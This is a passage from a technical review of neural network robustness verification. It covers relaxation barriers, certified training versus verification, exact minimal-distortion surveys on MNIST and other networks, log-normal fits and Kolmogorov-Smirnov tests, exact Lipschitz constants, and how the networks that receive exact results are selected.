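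A cutting plane is an inequality that removes impossible solutions from a relaxation. A unit with many inputs can have exponentially many cutting planes, so a practical verifier has to add only those that improve the bound most. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents two verifiers that use tighter inequalities for single units. The faster one propagates bounds through the layers, like the verifiers in Salman and colleagues' family, but it certified more than the best possible method within the barrier.

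Multi-neuron methods instead constrain the outputs of several ReLUs together. In the example, such a method could add y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 directly. But the verifier has to choose which groups of units to consider, since a layer of 100 units has 4,950 pairs.

Branching can also overcome the barrier, because fixing a ReLU as on or off removes its triangle relaxation. Salman and colleagues suggested combining branching with convex relaxation as future work, and *Beta-CROWN* and its successors do this on graphics processors. The barrier therefore limits one family of fast methods, and a verifier can exceed it by using more computation per image.

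### Training for one certificate and verifying with another

A certificate gap depends on the network as well as the verifier. Certified training can lower the bound it minimises by making the network more robust or by changing the weights so that the bound is tighter. Tjeng and colleagues' results suggest that the second effect occurs. At radius 0.1, a network trained for a linear certificate averaged 121 unstable ReLUs, compared with 546 for an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. Linear bounds are exact at stable ReLUs, so the first network is much easier to certify.

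The benefit can be limited to the training radius. On the same network, the number of unstable ReLUs jumped once the radius passed 0.102, just beyond the 0.1 used in training. This may explain an exception in Salman and colleagues' results. On CIFAR-10, networks trained for the linear certificate had median distance gaps of 32% to 43%, no better overall than networks trained in other ways. Their training radius was 0.031, but the average certified distances were between 0.049 and 0.087, so the comparison was made well outside the region optimised in training.

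The benefit can also be limited to one type of certificate. Maleki and colleagues tested two MNIST networks, each with a single hidden layer of 500 units, at radius 0.1. One was trained with a semidefinite bound and the other with a linear bound. They verified both networks with a linear certificate and with a semidefinite program that had not been used to train either network.

| Training | Certified by linear bound | Certified by semidefinite program | Accuracy under PGD |
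|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite | 42% | 88% | 90% |
| Linear | 82% | 88% | 88% |

Judged by the linear certificate alone, the second network looks almost twice as robust as the first. But PGD broke 12% of the images on the second network and the semidefinite program certified all the others, so its exact robust accuracy on these images is 88%. The first network's is between 88% and 90%. The network that looked much weaker is at least as robust. The linear certificate gap is 6 points on one network and 46 to 48 points on the other, so neither figure describes linear certificates in general. (All the published shares are even percentages, which suggests a sample of about 50 images, so the shares themselves may not hold closely for the full test set.)

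Full test-set results for an SDP-trained network of this design show the same mismatch. The network's own certificate gave an upper bound of 34.77% on its robust error, while Salman and colleagues' best linear bound was looser, at 60.14%. Salman and colleagues list the network as adversarially trained, but its weights and error rates match those of the SDP-trained network in Tjeng and colleagues' study.

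### Cascaded verification

Maleki and colleagues propose running several incomplete verifiers in order of cost and stopping as soon as one certifies the image. If the first verifier takes time T₁ per image and certifies n₁ of N images, and the second takes T₂, the total time is

N·T₁ + (N − n₁)·T₂

The linear certificate takes negligible time compared with the semidefinite program, which averaged 329 minutes per image. The cascade reduced the average to 191 minutes on the network trained with the semidefinite bound and to 59 minutes on the other network. These savings, 42% and 82%, equal the shares of images that the linear certificate had already settled.

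They saved more time by first solving the semidefinite program with some of its constraints left out. The loosest version certified 42% of images on the first network. Adding back just the condition that a ReLU's output is at least zero raised this to 88%. Adding back the rest certified no more images and more than doubled the running time.

In a harder test, apparently at radius 0.25, the linear certificate covered 14% of images and the semidefinite program covered 22%. Together they covered 36%, so no image was certified by both. The semidefinite program is the tighter relaxation in theory and should have certified many of the images that the linear bound did, but Maleki and colleagues report that it often failed to converge. The upper limit on robust accuracy in this test was 48%, so even the cascade of both methods may understate robust accuracy by up to 12 points. Maleki and colleagues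 did not run a complete verifier to find the exact value.

On a small network, a complete verifier may be no slower than an incomplete one. MIPVerify, which is complete, averaged 312 seconds per image on the SDP-trained network with a 20-minute limit. That is about one-sixtieth of the time the semidefinite program took on what appears to be the same network, although the hardware differed and MIPVerify left 16% of the test set undecided.

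### Loose bounds in certified training

Tighter bounds are usually better for verifying a finished network, but not necessarily for training one. Melis and colleagues note that training with linear relaxations consistently gives worse results than training with interval arithmetic, even though interval bounds are looser. One explanation they cite is that tighter relaxations make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimise. Salman and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the limit they found on the tightness of convex relaxations need not stop certified training from improving, because training can produce networks on which a loose bound is accurate.

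Training only on interval bounds restricts the network more than robustness requires. Recent methods give the interval bound less weight and combine it with adversarial examples. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 and TinyImageNet at radius 1/255.

| Dataset | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Interval bounds only | 67.49% | 55.99% |
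| CIFAR-10 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| TinyImageNet | Interval bounds only | 26.77% | 19.82% |
| TinyImageNet | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% |

Another method, SABR, computes interval bounds over a smaller box around an adversarial example, which limits the error that builds up with depth. SABR and AD-CERT minimise quantities that are not valid upper bounds on the worst-case loss, but the certified accuracy still holds because a separate verifier produces the proofs after training.

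Melis and colleagues deliberately use different methods for training and verification. They train partly with interval arithmetic and verify with α,β-CROWN. AD-CERT's accuracy under AutoAttack differs from its certified accuracy by at most 3.3 points, which also limits its certificate gap.

### Weak proofs and fragile networks

Three of the networks in this comparison have almost the same best linear bound on robust error, about 60%, but their exact results are very different.

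| Network | Radius | Best linear bound on robust error | Exact robust error | Share of uncertified images that are robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDP-trained, one layer of 500 units | 0.1 | 60.14% | 14.36% to 27.09% | 55% to 76% |
| Adversarially trained, two layers of 100 units | 0.1 | 61.59% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 44% to 74% |
| Trained for the linear bound, two layers of 100 units | 0.3 | 60.17% | 59.85% | 0.5% |

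On the third network, the certificate is low because the network is fragile at that radius. Nearly every uncertified image has an adversarial example, so improving the result much would require a different network rather than a better verifier. On the SDP-trained network, most of the uncertified images are robust, so the certificate is low mainly because the proof is weak. The same is probably true of the adversarially trained network, but MIPVerify left 18% of its images undecided, so up to 56% of the uncertified images could have adversarial examples.

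## Surveys of exact distances across images and networks

With exact distances for many images, researchers can study how robustness varies between images and whether those that are fragile on one network are also fragile on others. Bosman, Berger, Hoos and van Rijn call the spread of these distances over a set of images a "robustness distribution".

### Twelve MNIST networks

Bosman and colleagues surveyed the same 12 normally trained MNIST networks on which they had timed their parallel search. All are fully connected ReLU networks from the verification literature. For each network, they took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and left out those the network misclassified. They searched for the critical ε (the largest radius proved robust) of each remaining image, again in steps of 0.002 and allowing one hour per query. This gave 1,147 distances for training images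 and 1,154 for test images. With two queries running in parallel, the search took about 8,100 processor-hours.

The table shows five of the networks. The letters are for reference, with the published names in brackets.

| Network | Hidden layers | Training accuracy | Mean distance, training images | Mean distance, test images | Smallest distance (training / test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (net) | 2 × 512 | 99.6% | 0.042 | 0.038 | 0.013 / 0.005 |
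| B (relu_4_1024) | 3 × 1,024 | 94.5% | 0.073 | 0.068 | 0.005 / 0.003 |
| C (net_256x6) | 6 × 256 | 99.7% | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.001 / 0.001 |
| D (nn) | 2 × 256 | 74.5% | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.001 / 0.001 |
| E (relu_9_200) | 8 × 200 | 95.7% | 0.072 | 0.067 | 0.003 / 0.003 |

Accuracy does not predict robustness well here. Networks A and C are almost equally accurate on the training images, but C's mean distance is 70% larger. The mean does not predict the worst case well either, because the image with the smallest distance across both networks is one of C's.

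### Equal at one radius, far apart at another

Networks A and B show how much a comparison can depend on the radius. *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, by Bosman, Münz and colleagues, measured both again on larger samples of 1,000 training and 1,000 test images. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that are robust.

| Radius | A, first 100 training images | B, first 100 training images | A, larger sample | B, larger sample |
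|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 100% | 93% | 94.8% | 93.9% |
| 0.04 | 49% | 66% | 40.4% | 71.9% |

In the larger sample, the two networks are almost equal at radius 0.012, but B is ahead by more than 31 points at 0.04. A's distances are bunched together, so A loses more than half of its robust images between the two radii. A study that tested only at 0.012, a common choice, would miss the gap at 0.04.

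The near-tie also depends on excluding misclassified images. B misclassifies 6% to 7% of the larger sample. If misclassified images count as failures, as in the definition of robust accuracy used elsewhere in this field, B drops to about 88% at radius 0.012 and A to between 92% and 94%.

The first 100 images also made A look too robust. None of its correctly classified training images failed at 0.012, but about 5% of the larger sample did. If 5% of images fail at that distance, a sample of 99 would include none of them only about once in 200 tries, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The later figures may come from test images, on which A is less robust.

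Bosman and colleagues want a single measure that is based on the whole distribution and takes less computation, and Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues propose a new measure of robustness in *Robustness Margin*. But when the curves of two networks cross, any single number must give some radii more weight than others. On the training images, for example, B is more robust than C at radii below 0.06 but less robust from 0.08 upwards.

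### What a log-normal shape would mean

Bosman and colleagues report that the distances on 11 of the 12 networks are consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. If M is the median distance and s the standard deviation of the logarithms, the share of images with a distance below ε is

Φ(ln(ε/M)/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from its mean. Distances then vary by factors: an image with less than half the median distance is as rare as one with more than twice the median.

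This matters most for fragile images. On network E, the training distances have a mean of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038. A log-normal distribution with these values has M ≈ 0.064 and s ≈ 0.50. The table compares it with a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation.

| Radius | Share of images below it, log-normal | Share of images below it, normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.00001% | 3.9% |
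| 0.012 | 0.04% | 5.7% |
| 0.03 | 6.4% | 13.5% |
| 0.15 | 95.8% | 98.0% |

The normal distribution can't be exactly right, since it gives 2.9% of images a negative distance. The log-normal has a long tail of very robust images and almost no very fragile ones. If the log-normal held, someone could measure 100 images, fit M and s, and estimate how many of a million images would fail at a small radius.

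The measured distances don't support using the fitted log-normal to extrapolate to fragile images. Network E had an image with a recorded distance of 0.003 among its 95 training images and another among its 97 test images. Unless the verifier ran out of time just above that radius, the true distances are below 0.005, where the fitted log-normal puts one image in seven million. Fitting the logarithms directly would give the tail more weight, but the example shows that such an extrapolation can be badly wrong.

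Bosman and colleagues leave open why the distances should be log-normal, but they suggest a link to gradients, which other researchers have found to be nearly log-normal in trained networks. This is somewhat plausible because the minimal distortion of a linear classifier is its margin divided by the size of its gradient. If the margin and gradient size were jointly log-normal, their ratio would also be log-normal. Nobody appears to have tested whether this explains the measured distances.

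### What the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can detect

The evidence for the log-normal shape comes from the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. It finds the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves, in this case the measured share of images below each distance and the share that the log-normal predicts. With n images, the standard test rejects the log-normal at the 5% level if the gap exceeds about

1.36/√n

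For the 95 images of network E, this is 14 percentage points. The log-normal and normal curves in the example above differ by at most 10 points, so a test with 95 images would often fail to reject either. One very fragile image in 95 moves the measured curve by only about 1 point, so the test is nearly useless for checking the fragile tail.

Fitting the curve to the same data makes the test even more lenient, because the fitted curve is already close to the measured one. The usual correction, from Lilliefors, lowers the threshold to about 0.89/√n, or 9 points for 95 images. Bosman and colleagues fitted their curves to the measured distances and mention no correction. If they used the standard threshold, the test would reject a truly log-normal distribution in far fewer than 5% of samples, and would also fail to reject many distributions that are not log-normal. The 11 results are also not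 independent, because they tested all the networks on the same images.

When Bosman and colleagues measured 400 further training images on five of the networks, the test no longer supported a log-normal shape. They attribute this to the test being too strict for large samples, especially when the distances lie on a grid. The grid may contribute, since rounding distances down to steps of 0.002 can shift the curve by up to about 3 points on network E and 6 points on the least robust networks, while the test's threshold for 400 images is about 7 points. But a simpler explanation is that the log-normal model is wrong and the larger sample made the error easier to detect. The log-normal is a reasonable rough description of the middle of these distributions, but the evidence doesn't establish it as their true shape.

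### The earlier report of normal distributions

Bosman and colleagues present their finding as contradicting *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which reported that distances often follow a normal distribution. The two studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues used an incomplete verifier on 34 networks, so most of their distances are certified radii. On the one network where they also computed exact distances, the nonzero certified radii ranged from 44% to 100% of the exact ones. Because this ratio varies so much between images, the distribution of certified radii need not have the same shape as the distribution of exact distances.

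Liu and colleagues tested the first 100 correctly classified images on each network with the D'Agostino-Pearson test, which checks whether a sample is too lopsided or has tails too heavy or too light to be normal. They report that 25 networks passed at the 5% level and 9 failed, but their published p-values are below 0.05 for at least 12 networks and below 0.01 for 9. The exact distances on their one small network also failed the test.

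So the only exact distances in the earlier study are evidence against a normal distribution, and the two papers disagree less than they seem to. Neither paper establishes whether a normal or log-normal distribution fits better, because Liu and colleagues did not test the log-normal, and Bosman and colleagues do not directly compare the two on the same distances.

On the network with exact results, which had three hidden layers of 30 units, Liu and colleagues measured the distance from each image to the nearest change in the network's answer. They tested 100 correctly classified images, 100 misclassified ones and several sets of adversarial examples. The correctly classified images were much further from a change than the others. This makes sense for adversarial examples from strong attacks such as Carlini-Wagner, which look for the nearest wrong answer and therefore stop just past the boundary.

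They proposed rejecting any input that is too close to the decision boundary. Exact verification took 11 seconds per query even on this tiny network, so the filter uses certified radii instead. On a convolutional MNIST network, a threshold of 0.01 rejected 75% of ordinary misclassified images and all the Carlini-Wagner examples, but only 3% of correctly classified images. An attacker who knows about the filter could look for adversarial examples further past the boundary. On a CIFAR-10 network, even a simple one-step attack produced examples with the same average certified radius as correctly classified images.

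### Training images and test images

Bosman and colleagues tested whether networks are more robust around their training images than around new ones. They compared the two sets of distances with a two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and found no significant difference on any of the 12 networks. They conclude that training images are enough to measure a network's overall robustness.

With fewer than 100 images in each set, however, the statistical test requires a gap of about 20 percentage points. The means suggest a smaller difference. The mean for test images was lower than the mean for training images on 10 networks and equal on the other two, averaging about 7% lower. Since every network was tested on the same images, this could just mean that the first 100 test images are slightly harder than the first 100 training images.

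Bosman, Münz and colleagues used larger samples, which reduced the gap needed for a significant result to about 6 points. The training and test distances now differed significantly on network A, but not on B or a third network. The study also compared training and test images separately for each digit, and 8 of the 30 p-values were below 0.05, where chance alone would produce one or two. Robustness on training images therefore approximates robustness on test images well, but the two are not always the same.

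### Fragile images on different networks

Bosman and colleagues also checked whether images that are fragile on one network are fragile on others. For every pair of networks, they ranked the images by distance and computed the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Images | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
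| Test | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

A correlation of 0.39 means that an image's rank on one network accounts for only about 15% of the variation in its rank on the other. A and B had the lowest correlation on both sets of images, so an image that takes a large perturbation to misclassify on A may take only a small one on B. Even when the distances are similar, the two networks may assign their nearest adversarial examples to different classes.

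For nearly every pair of networks, the correlation was lower on test images than on training images. Between E and a network with two hidden layers of 50 units, it fell from 0.74 on training images to 0.27 on test images. With about 95 images, the sampling error of a single correlation is roughly ±0.2, so a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Bosman and colleagues suggest that training makes networks treat the same training images similarly, and that this similarity carries over only partly to new images.

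Networks with similar architectures tended to have higher correlations, but the survey includes only one trained copy of each. Random variation in training may also matter. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports large differences in certified robustness between networks that differ in their random seed. Separating the effects of architecture and seed would require several trained copies of each network.

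### Differences between classes

A network can be almost equally accurate on all classes but more robust on some than on others. Network A classifies between 96.8% and 99.0% of each digit's test images correctly. Bosman, Münz and colleagues compared the distances for 100 test images of every digit on A, B and a third network. The distributions differed significantly for about four in five pairs of digits. One network could also be more robust than another on some digits and less robust on others.

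They then measured targeted distances from images of a 9 to each of the other digits. These distances also differed significantly between most targets, and between networks for the same target. On network A, the distances from 9 to 6 varied widely and seemed to form three clusters, which they do not explain.

Targeted distances are useful when some mistakes are worse than others. Bosman, Münz and colleagues give the example of a 130 km/h speed limit sign, which is much more dangerous to mistake for a stop sign than for a 120 km/h limit. The untargeted distance measures only how far away the nearest mistake is, which may be the harmless one.

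### Adversarially trained and convolutional networks

Bosman and colleagues retrained networks B and D adversarially, once with a one-step attack at radius 0.2 and once with PGD at radius 0.3. The mean distance for training images rose in both cases:

| Network | Normal training | One-step adversarial training | PGD adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.073 | 0.244 | 0.290 |
| D | 0.030 | 0.188 | 0.270 |

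Distances increased across the whole distribution, from fragile images to robust ones. The gain is consistent with the exact test of adversarial training on Carlini and colleagues' much smaller network. But PGD training also lowered B's accuracy on training images from 94.5% to 78.0%, and the means exclude misclassified images. If those images are counted as having zero distance, B's mean is about 0.247 with PGD and 0.237 with the one-step attack, which reduces PGD's advantage over the one-step attack from 19% to 4%.

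With these changes, the distances usually did not fit a log-normal distribution. The test rejected log-normality in 7 of 8 cases on the two adversarially trained MNIST architectures. On six convolutional MNIST networks, it did so in 9 of 12 cases, including all four for normally trained networks. One possible reason is that adversarial training pushes many distances towards the training radius, but this wouldn't explain the results for the normally trained convolutional networks.

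On harder tasks, the verifier often could not determine the distances precisely enough to show how they were distributed. The survey used α,β-CROWN for the convolutional MNIST networks and for the networks trained on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic sign photographs. The table gives results for some of the test sets. An image is "interrupted" if a query inside the final interval ran out of time or memory, and "unsolved" if no query succeeded.

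| Network | Training | Interrupted | Unsolved | Average interval width | Log-normal rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, B | Normal | 19% | 0% | 0.003 | No |
| MNIST, B | PGD | 31% | 0% | 0.003 | Yes |
| MNIST, convolutional | Normal | 78% | 0% | 0.016 | Yes |
| MNIST, convolutional | PGD, radius 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 0.036 | Yes |
| GTSRB, fully connected | Normal | 63% | 0% | 0.010 | Yes |
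| GTSRB, fully connected | PGD | 85% | 0% | 0.029 | No |
| GTSRB, convolutional | PGD | 100% | 0% | 0.048 | Not testable |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Normal | 39% | 22% | 0.007 | No |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | PGD | 51% | 47% | 0.046 | No |

The "no" entries for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB are weak evidence for a log-normal shape. The study lists only 19 test images for the last network, and with so few, the test needs a gap of about 30 points to reject that shape. The recorded distances there are also only the lower ends of intervals. They average 0.010, while the intervals average 0.046 wide. On the GTSRB convolutional networks, many lower ends were zero, which a log-normal distribution doesn't allow.

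Wide intervals can also make the effect of training unclear. On one convolutional MNIST architecture, the mean distance is between 0.127 and 0.143 with normal training and between 0.133 and 0.186 with PGD training at radius 0.1, so either version could be more robust on average. With PGD training at radius 0.3, the mean is at least 0.288, so that version is clearly more robust on average than the other two.

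The type of training affected the verifier's precision. On a smaller convolutional MNIST network, DiffAI, a form of certified training, halved the average interval from 0.012 to 0.006, while PGD training tripled it to 0.037. The searches took 160 hours on graphics processors for the DiffAI network and 1,957 hours for the PGD network.

### Exact Lipschitz constants

Complete verifiers solve for the distance to an error, but the same mathematics can measure how steep a network is. The local Lipschitz constant L is the largest change in a network's output per unit of distance between any two inputs in a region. If L applies to the margin within radius r of an image x, then

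ρ(x) ≥ min(r, m(x)/L)

because the margin can't fall to zero over a shorter distance. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, introduced what they believed was the first method for computing L exactly in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms.

For a smooth function with one output, L is the largest size of its gradient in the region. When distances are measured in ℓ∞, this size is the sum of the absolute values of the partial derivatives. A ReLU network has no gradient at its kinks, and software can give a wrong value there. Jordan and Dimakis give the example of 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x everywhere and so has a slope of 1. The machine-learning library PyTorch sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, so it computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that such errors can occur only in networks that a random choice of weights would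 almost never produce.

Their method, LipMIP, turns the gradient calculation into a mixed-integer program:

1. Encode the network as MIPVerify does, with a binary variable a for each ReLU (1 for on, 0 for off).
2. Work backwards from the output, as software does when it computes a gradient. At each ReLU, multiply the incoming gradient g by a.
3. Replace the product h = a·g with linear inequalities. If g lies between l and u, these are l·a ≤ h ≤ u·a and g − u(1 − a) ≤ h ≤ g − l(1 − a). They force h = g when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0.
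4. Maximise the size of the gradient at the input.

If the solver stops early, it still gives a valid upper bound on L. Jordan and Dimakis also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation of L in every case, under a standard assumption about the hardness of logical satisfiability. They don't expect LipMIP to handle the largest image classifiers. They propose using it to measure the error of faster estimates, much as researchers use exact distances to evaluate attacks.

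An exact Lipschitz constant doesn't give an exact distance. In the one-input network used earlier, the margin at x = 0 is 1 and the nearest errors begin just beyond a distance of 2. Within radius 1, the steepest slope is 1, so the formula guarantees a distance of 1. Extending the region beyond x = 1 brings in a slope of −2, and the guarantee falls to 0.5. The best guarantee is therefore 1, which is half the true distance and less than the 1.23 that interval arithmetic certified. The formula treats the margin as falling at the steepest rate all the way from the image, but in this network the margin first rises.

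In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) compute an upper bound on L with a semidefinite program, then run a test that can confirm that the bound is exact. With hundreds of ReLUs, this program becomes too large to solve, so the method first builds a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input.

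## Which networks and images receive an exact number

Researchers choose networks on which they expect a verifier to finish, and the verifier then finishes on only some images. The published exact results may therefore describe unusual networks and images.

### Images on which the search finishes

On Carlini and colleagues' normally trained network, the attack's average ℓ∞ distance was almost twice as large in the cases Reluplex did not finish as in those it did. The table also makes this comparison for the ℓ1 norm and the adversarially trained network. The last column is calculated from the published averages for the finished cases and for all 90 cases.

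| Network and norm | Finished cases | Attack's average distance, finished | Attack's average distance, unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.078 |
| Normal, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 7.95 |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.29 |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 12.5 |

In every row, Reluplex tended to finish when the attack had found an adversarial example close to the image. The number of queries can't explain this in the ℓ∞ norm, because bisection needs seven halvings from a distance of 0.078 and six from 0.042. A more likely reason is that when the example is farther away, each query covers a larger ball, in which more ReLUs can switch on or off.

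The attack's performance on the finished cases may also not be typical. In the finished cases on the normally trained network, the exact ℓ∞ distance was on average 11.6% shorter than the distance the attack found. In the other 52 cases, Reluplex had improved on the attack by only about 1.9% when it stopped. The attack may have done better on those cases, or Reluplex may not have had time to find closer adversarial examples.

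Reluplex finished more than twice as many ℓ∞ cases on the adversarially trained network as on the normal one. Distance doesn't explain this difference, because the adversarially trained network had much larger distances. Reluplex finished 35 cases on both networks, 46 only on the adversarially trained one, 3 only on the normal one and 6 on neither.

Carlini and colleagues tested one explanation, that the adversarially trained network makes less use of its ReLUs' nonlinearity. They counted the ReLUs that changed state between each image and its adversarial example, and found no statistically significant difference between the networks. But the count covers only those two points. A ReLU can be on at both and switch off elsewhere in the ball, in which case the verifier has to consider both states. The adversarially trained network may therefore have had more stable ReLUs.

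When the radius is fixed, a few images require most of the computation. On the adversarially trained MNIST network with two layers of 200 units, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier explored an average of 87 subproblems per image, but at most three for 95% of the images. The remaining 5% accounted for about 99% of the subproblems. The verifier finished every image, but with a much shorter time limit, nearly all the undecided images would have come from that 5%.

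Researchers also choose which images to test. Carlini and colleagues picked their 10 digits arbitrarily and called the choice of a representative set an open question. Marro and Lombardi sampled evenly across classes but removed every image on which MIPVerify crashed in at least one setting. A crash on one network could therefore remove an image from the results for the others.

### Stable ReLUs and feasible networks

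The number of ReLUs in a network does not reliably predict whether a verifier will finish. The table shows averages per image for six of Tjeng and colleagues' networks. The fifth column gives the number of classes the verifier could rule out before the main search.

| Network | Radius | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Classes ruled out | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified training | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
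| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial training | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.7 s |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified training | 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.3 s |
| MNIST, two layers of 200, adversarial training | 0.1 | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
| MNIST, one layer of 500, SDP-trained | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.4 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual, certified training | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15.2 s |

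The first two networks have identical architectures, but the adversarially trained one has 4.5 times as many unstable ReLUs and took 39 times as long to verify. The large convolutional network is nearly 100 times as large as the SDP-trained one but has almost the same number of unstable ReLUs. It was much faster to verify, probably in part because the verifier could rule out most of the classes in advance.

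When few ReLUs are unstable, the relaxation is often tight enough for the solver to finish an image immediately. The solver explored an average of 1.9 subproblems per image on the first network and 750 on the second.

Tjeng and colleagues believe that training for robustness itself makes ReLUs stable. A robust network has to respond very little to small changes in an image while still telling different images apart. It can do this if most ReLUs keep the same state throughout the ball around each image but have different states for different images.

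A stable ReLU acts as a linear function over the ball. On average, 97.5% of the ReLUs are stable in the first network and 98.2% in the residual network. Exact results therefore come disproportionately from networks that are close to linear around each test image.

The residual network is also too inaccurate for most practical uses. It misclassifies 72.93% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without any perturbation, so robustness was in question for only the other 2,707. MIPVerify left 31 of those (1.1%) undecided.

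### Changing a network to make it verifiable

Researchers can also modify a network so that the verifier can finish. The exact result then applies to the modified network, which may be more or less robust than the original.

Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 90% of the hidden-layer weights in their SDP-trained network to zero. This eliminated nearly all the timeouts and cut the mean verification time from 312 to 22 seconds, but the proven lower bound on robust error rose.

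In *VNN*, Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024) go through a trained network one layer at a time and solve a linear program that minimizes the total size of the layer's weights, which drives many of them to zero. The program requires every ReLU to keep its state, and the network to keep its answer, on a set of 200 validation images.

The result was tested with Marabou on an MNIST network with two layers of 50 units. The 1,800 cases paired each of 200 test images with each of its nine wrong classes, and each case had a limit of 600 seconds.

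| Original network | Sparse network: robust | Sparse network: not robust | Sparse network: timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Not robust | 269 | 275 | 261 |
| Timeout | 927 | 0 | 27 |

Verification timed out in 954 cases for the original network and 288 for the sparse one. The original is therefore robust in between 41 and 995 cases, and the sparse network in between 1,237 and 1,525. These ranges don't overlap, so the sparse network is certainly more robust on these cases, and using its exact results to estimate the original's robustness would greatly overstate it. Baninajjar and colleagues also note that the sparse network was robust in every case where the original was shown to be, but there were only 41 such cases.

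Removing small weights doesn't always make verification easier. Baninajjar and colleagues also tested nine published versions of a network with seven layers of 200 units. Other researchers had made these versions by removing 10% to 90% of the network's weights. With an incomplete verifier, they were no easier to verify than the original.

Networks can be trained to be easier to verify. Xiao and colleagues found that encouraging sparse weights alone made some intractable verification problems tractable. Encouraging stable ReLUs as well made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

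Marro and Lombardi trained a third of their networks with this method, and their results are less consistent. The table gives the percentage of images on which MIPVerify reached a proven optimum. The ReLU counts were calculated from the published architectures, before any pruning.

| Architecture | Parameters | ReLUs | Normal training | Adversarial training | Adversarial and stability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
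| MNIST A | 79,510 | 100 | 95.4% | 99.6% | 82.5% |
| MNIST B | 2,674 | 256 | 74.6% | 85.7% | 75.6% |
| MNIST C | 3,098 | 288 | 86.2% | 97.3% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 A | 18,234 | 1,800 | 81.2% | 82.5% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 B | 11,330 | 980 | 56.3% | 58.9% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 1,922 | 464 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Stability training raised the share of images that received an exact number on two of the CIFAR-10 architectures but lowered it on all three MNIST architectures. One possible reason is that the training encourages ReLUs to be stable within a fixed radius, 0.05 for MNIST, while a search for the minimal distortion may have to extend beyond that radius.

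On CIFAR-10, the stability-trained networks were also only 32% to 37% accurate, 13 to 18 percentage points below those with adversarial training alone. The attack pool came closest to the exact distances on one of these stability-trained networks, which classifies only a third of the images correctly.

Adversarial training never lowered the share of finished images in this table, which is consistent with Carlini and colleagues' experience. But Bosman and colleagues found the opposite on several networks, so adversarial training does not consistently make networks easier or harder to verify.

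### How researchers choose the networks

Marro and Lombardi spent about four months searching by hand for architectures that balanced accuracy against MIPVerify's ability to finish. This was a reasonable way to get exact distances, but it means they chose the networks partly for being easy to verify, and it led to low accuracy on CIFAR-10. The parameter counts also make the set look more varied in size than it is, since MNIST A has the most parameters but the fewest ReLUs.

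Baninajjar and colleagues give exact results only for the smallest of their MNIST networks. On the larger ones, more than 75% of the cases timed out.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a different selection process for the networks in the annual verification competition. A benchmark is a set of related queries, each with its own network, property and time limit. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limits, which may total at most six hours. The teams that enter tools then vote on the benchmarks. A benchmark joins the regular track if at least half of the teams choose it, and the extended track if it gets fewer votes but at least one. In 2025, there were 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, and every proposal received a vote.

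These rules are sensible for comparing tools, but they limit what the results say about networks:

- Six hours divided among 10,000 images would leave about two seconds for each, so a benchmark usually can't cover a full test set.
- Teams may prefer benchmarks that their own tools can handle, although the rules don't require this.
- The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points however many queries it settles. If one tool settles 5 of 100 queries and the others none, it still gets 100.

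A large network can therefore appear in the competition even if no one has measured its robust accuracy. One 2025 benchmark, vggnet16, shares its name with an ImageNet classifier that has about 138 million parameters. It was in the extended track, so fewer than half of the teams had voted for it.

### Current size limits

The number of units that complete verification can handle varies widely. Carlini and colleagues' 2017 paper put the limit at a few hundred, and Tjeng and colleagues soon passed 100,000 on a network with certified training. Yet in 2024, Marabou timed out on most cases for normally trained networks with a few hundred units.

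In 2026, a network's training still matters as much as its size. α,β-CROWN performed far better on Melis and colleagues' student networks than on their adversarially trained teachers, which have the same architecture.

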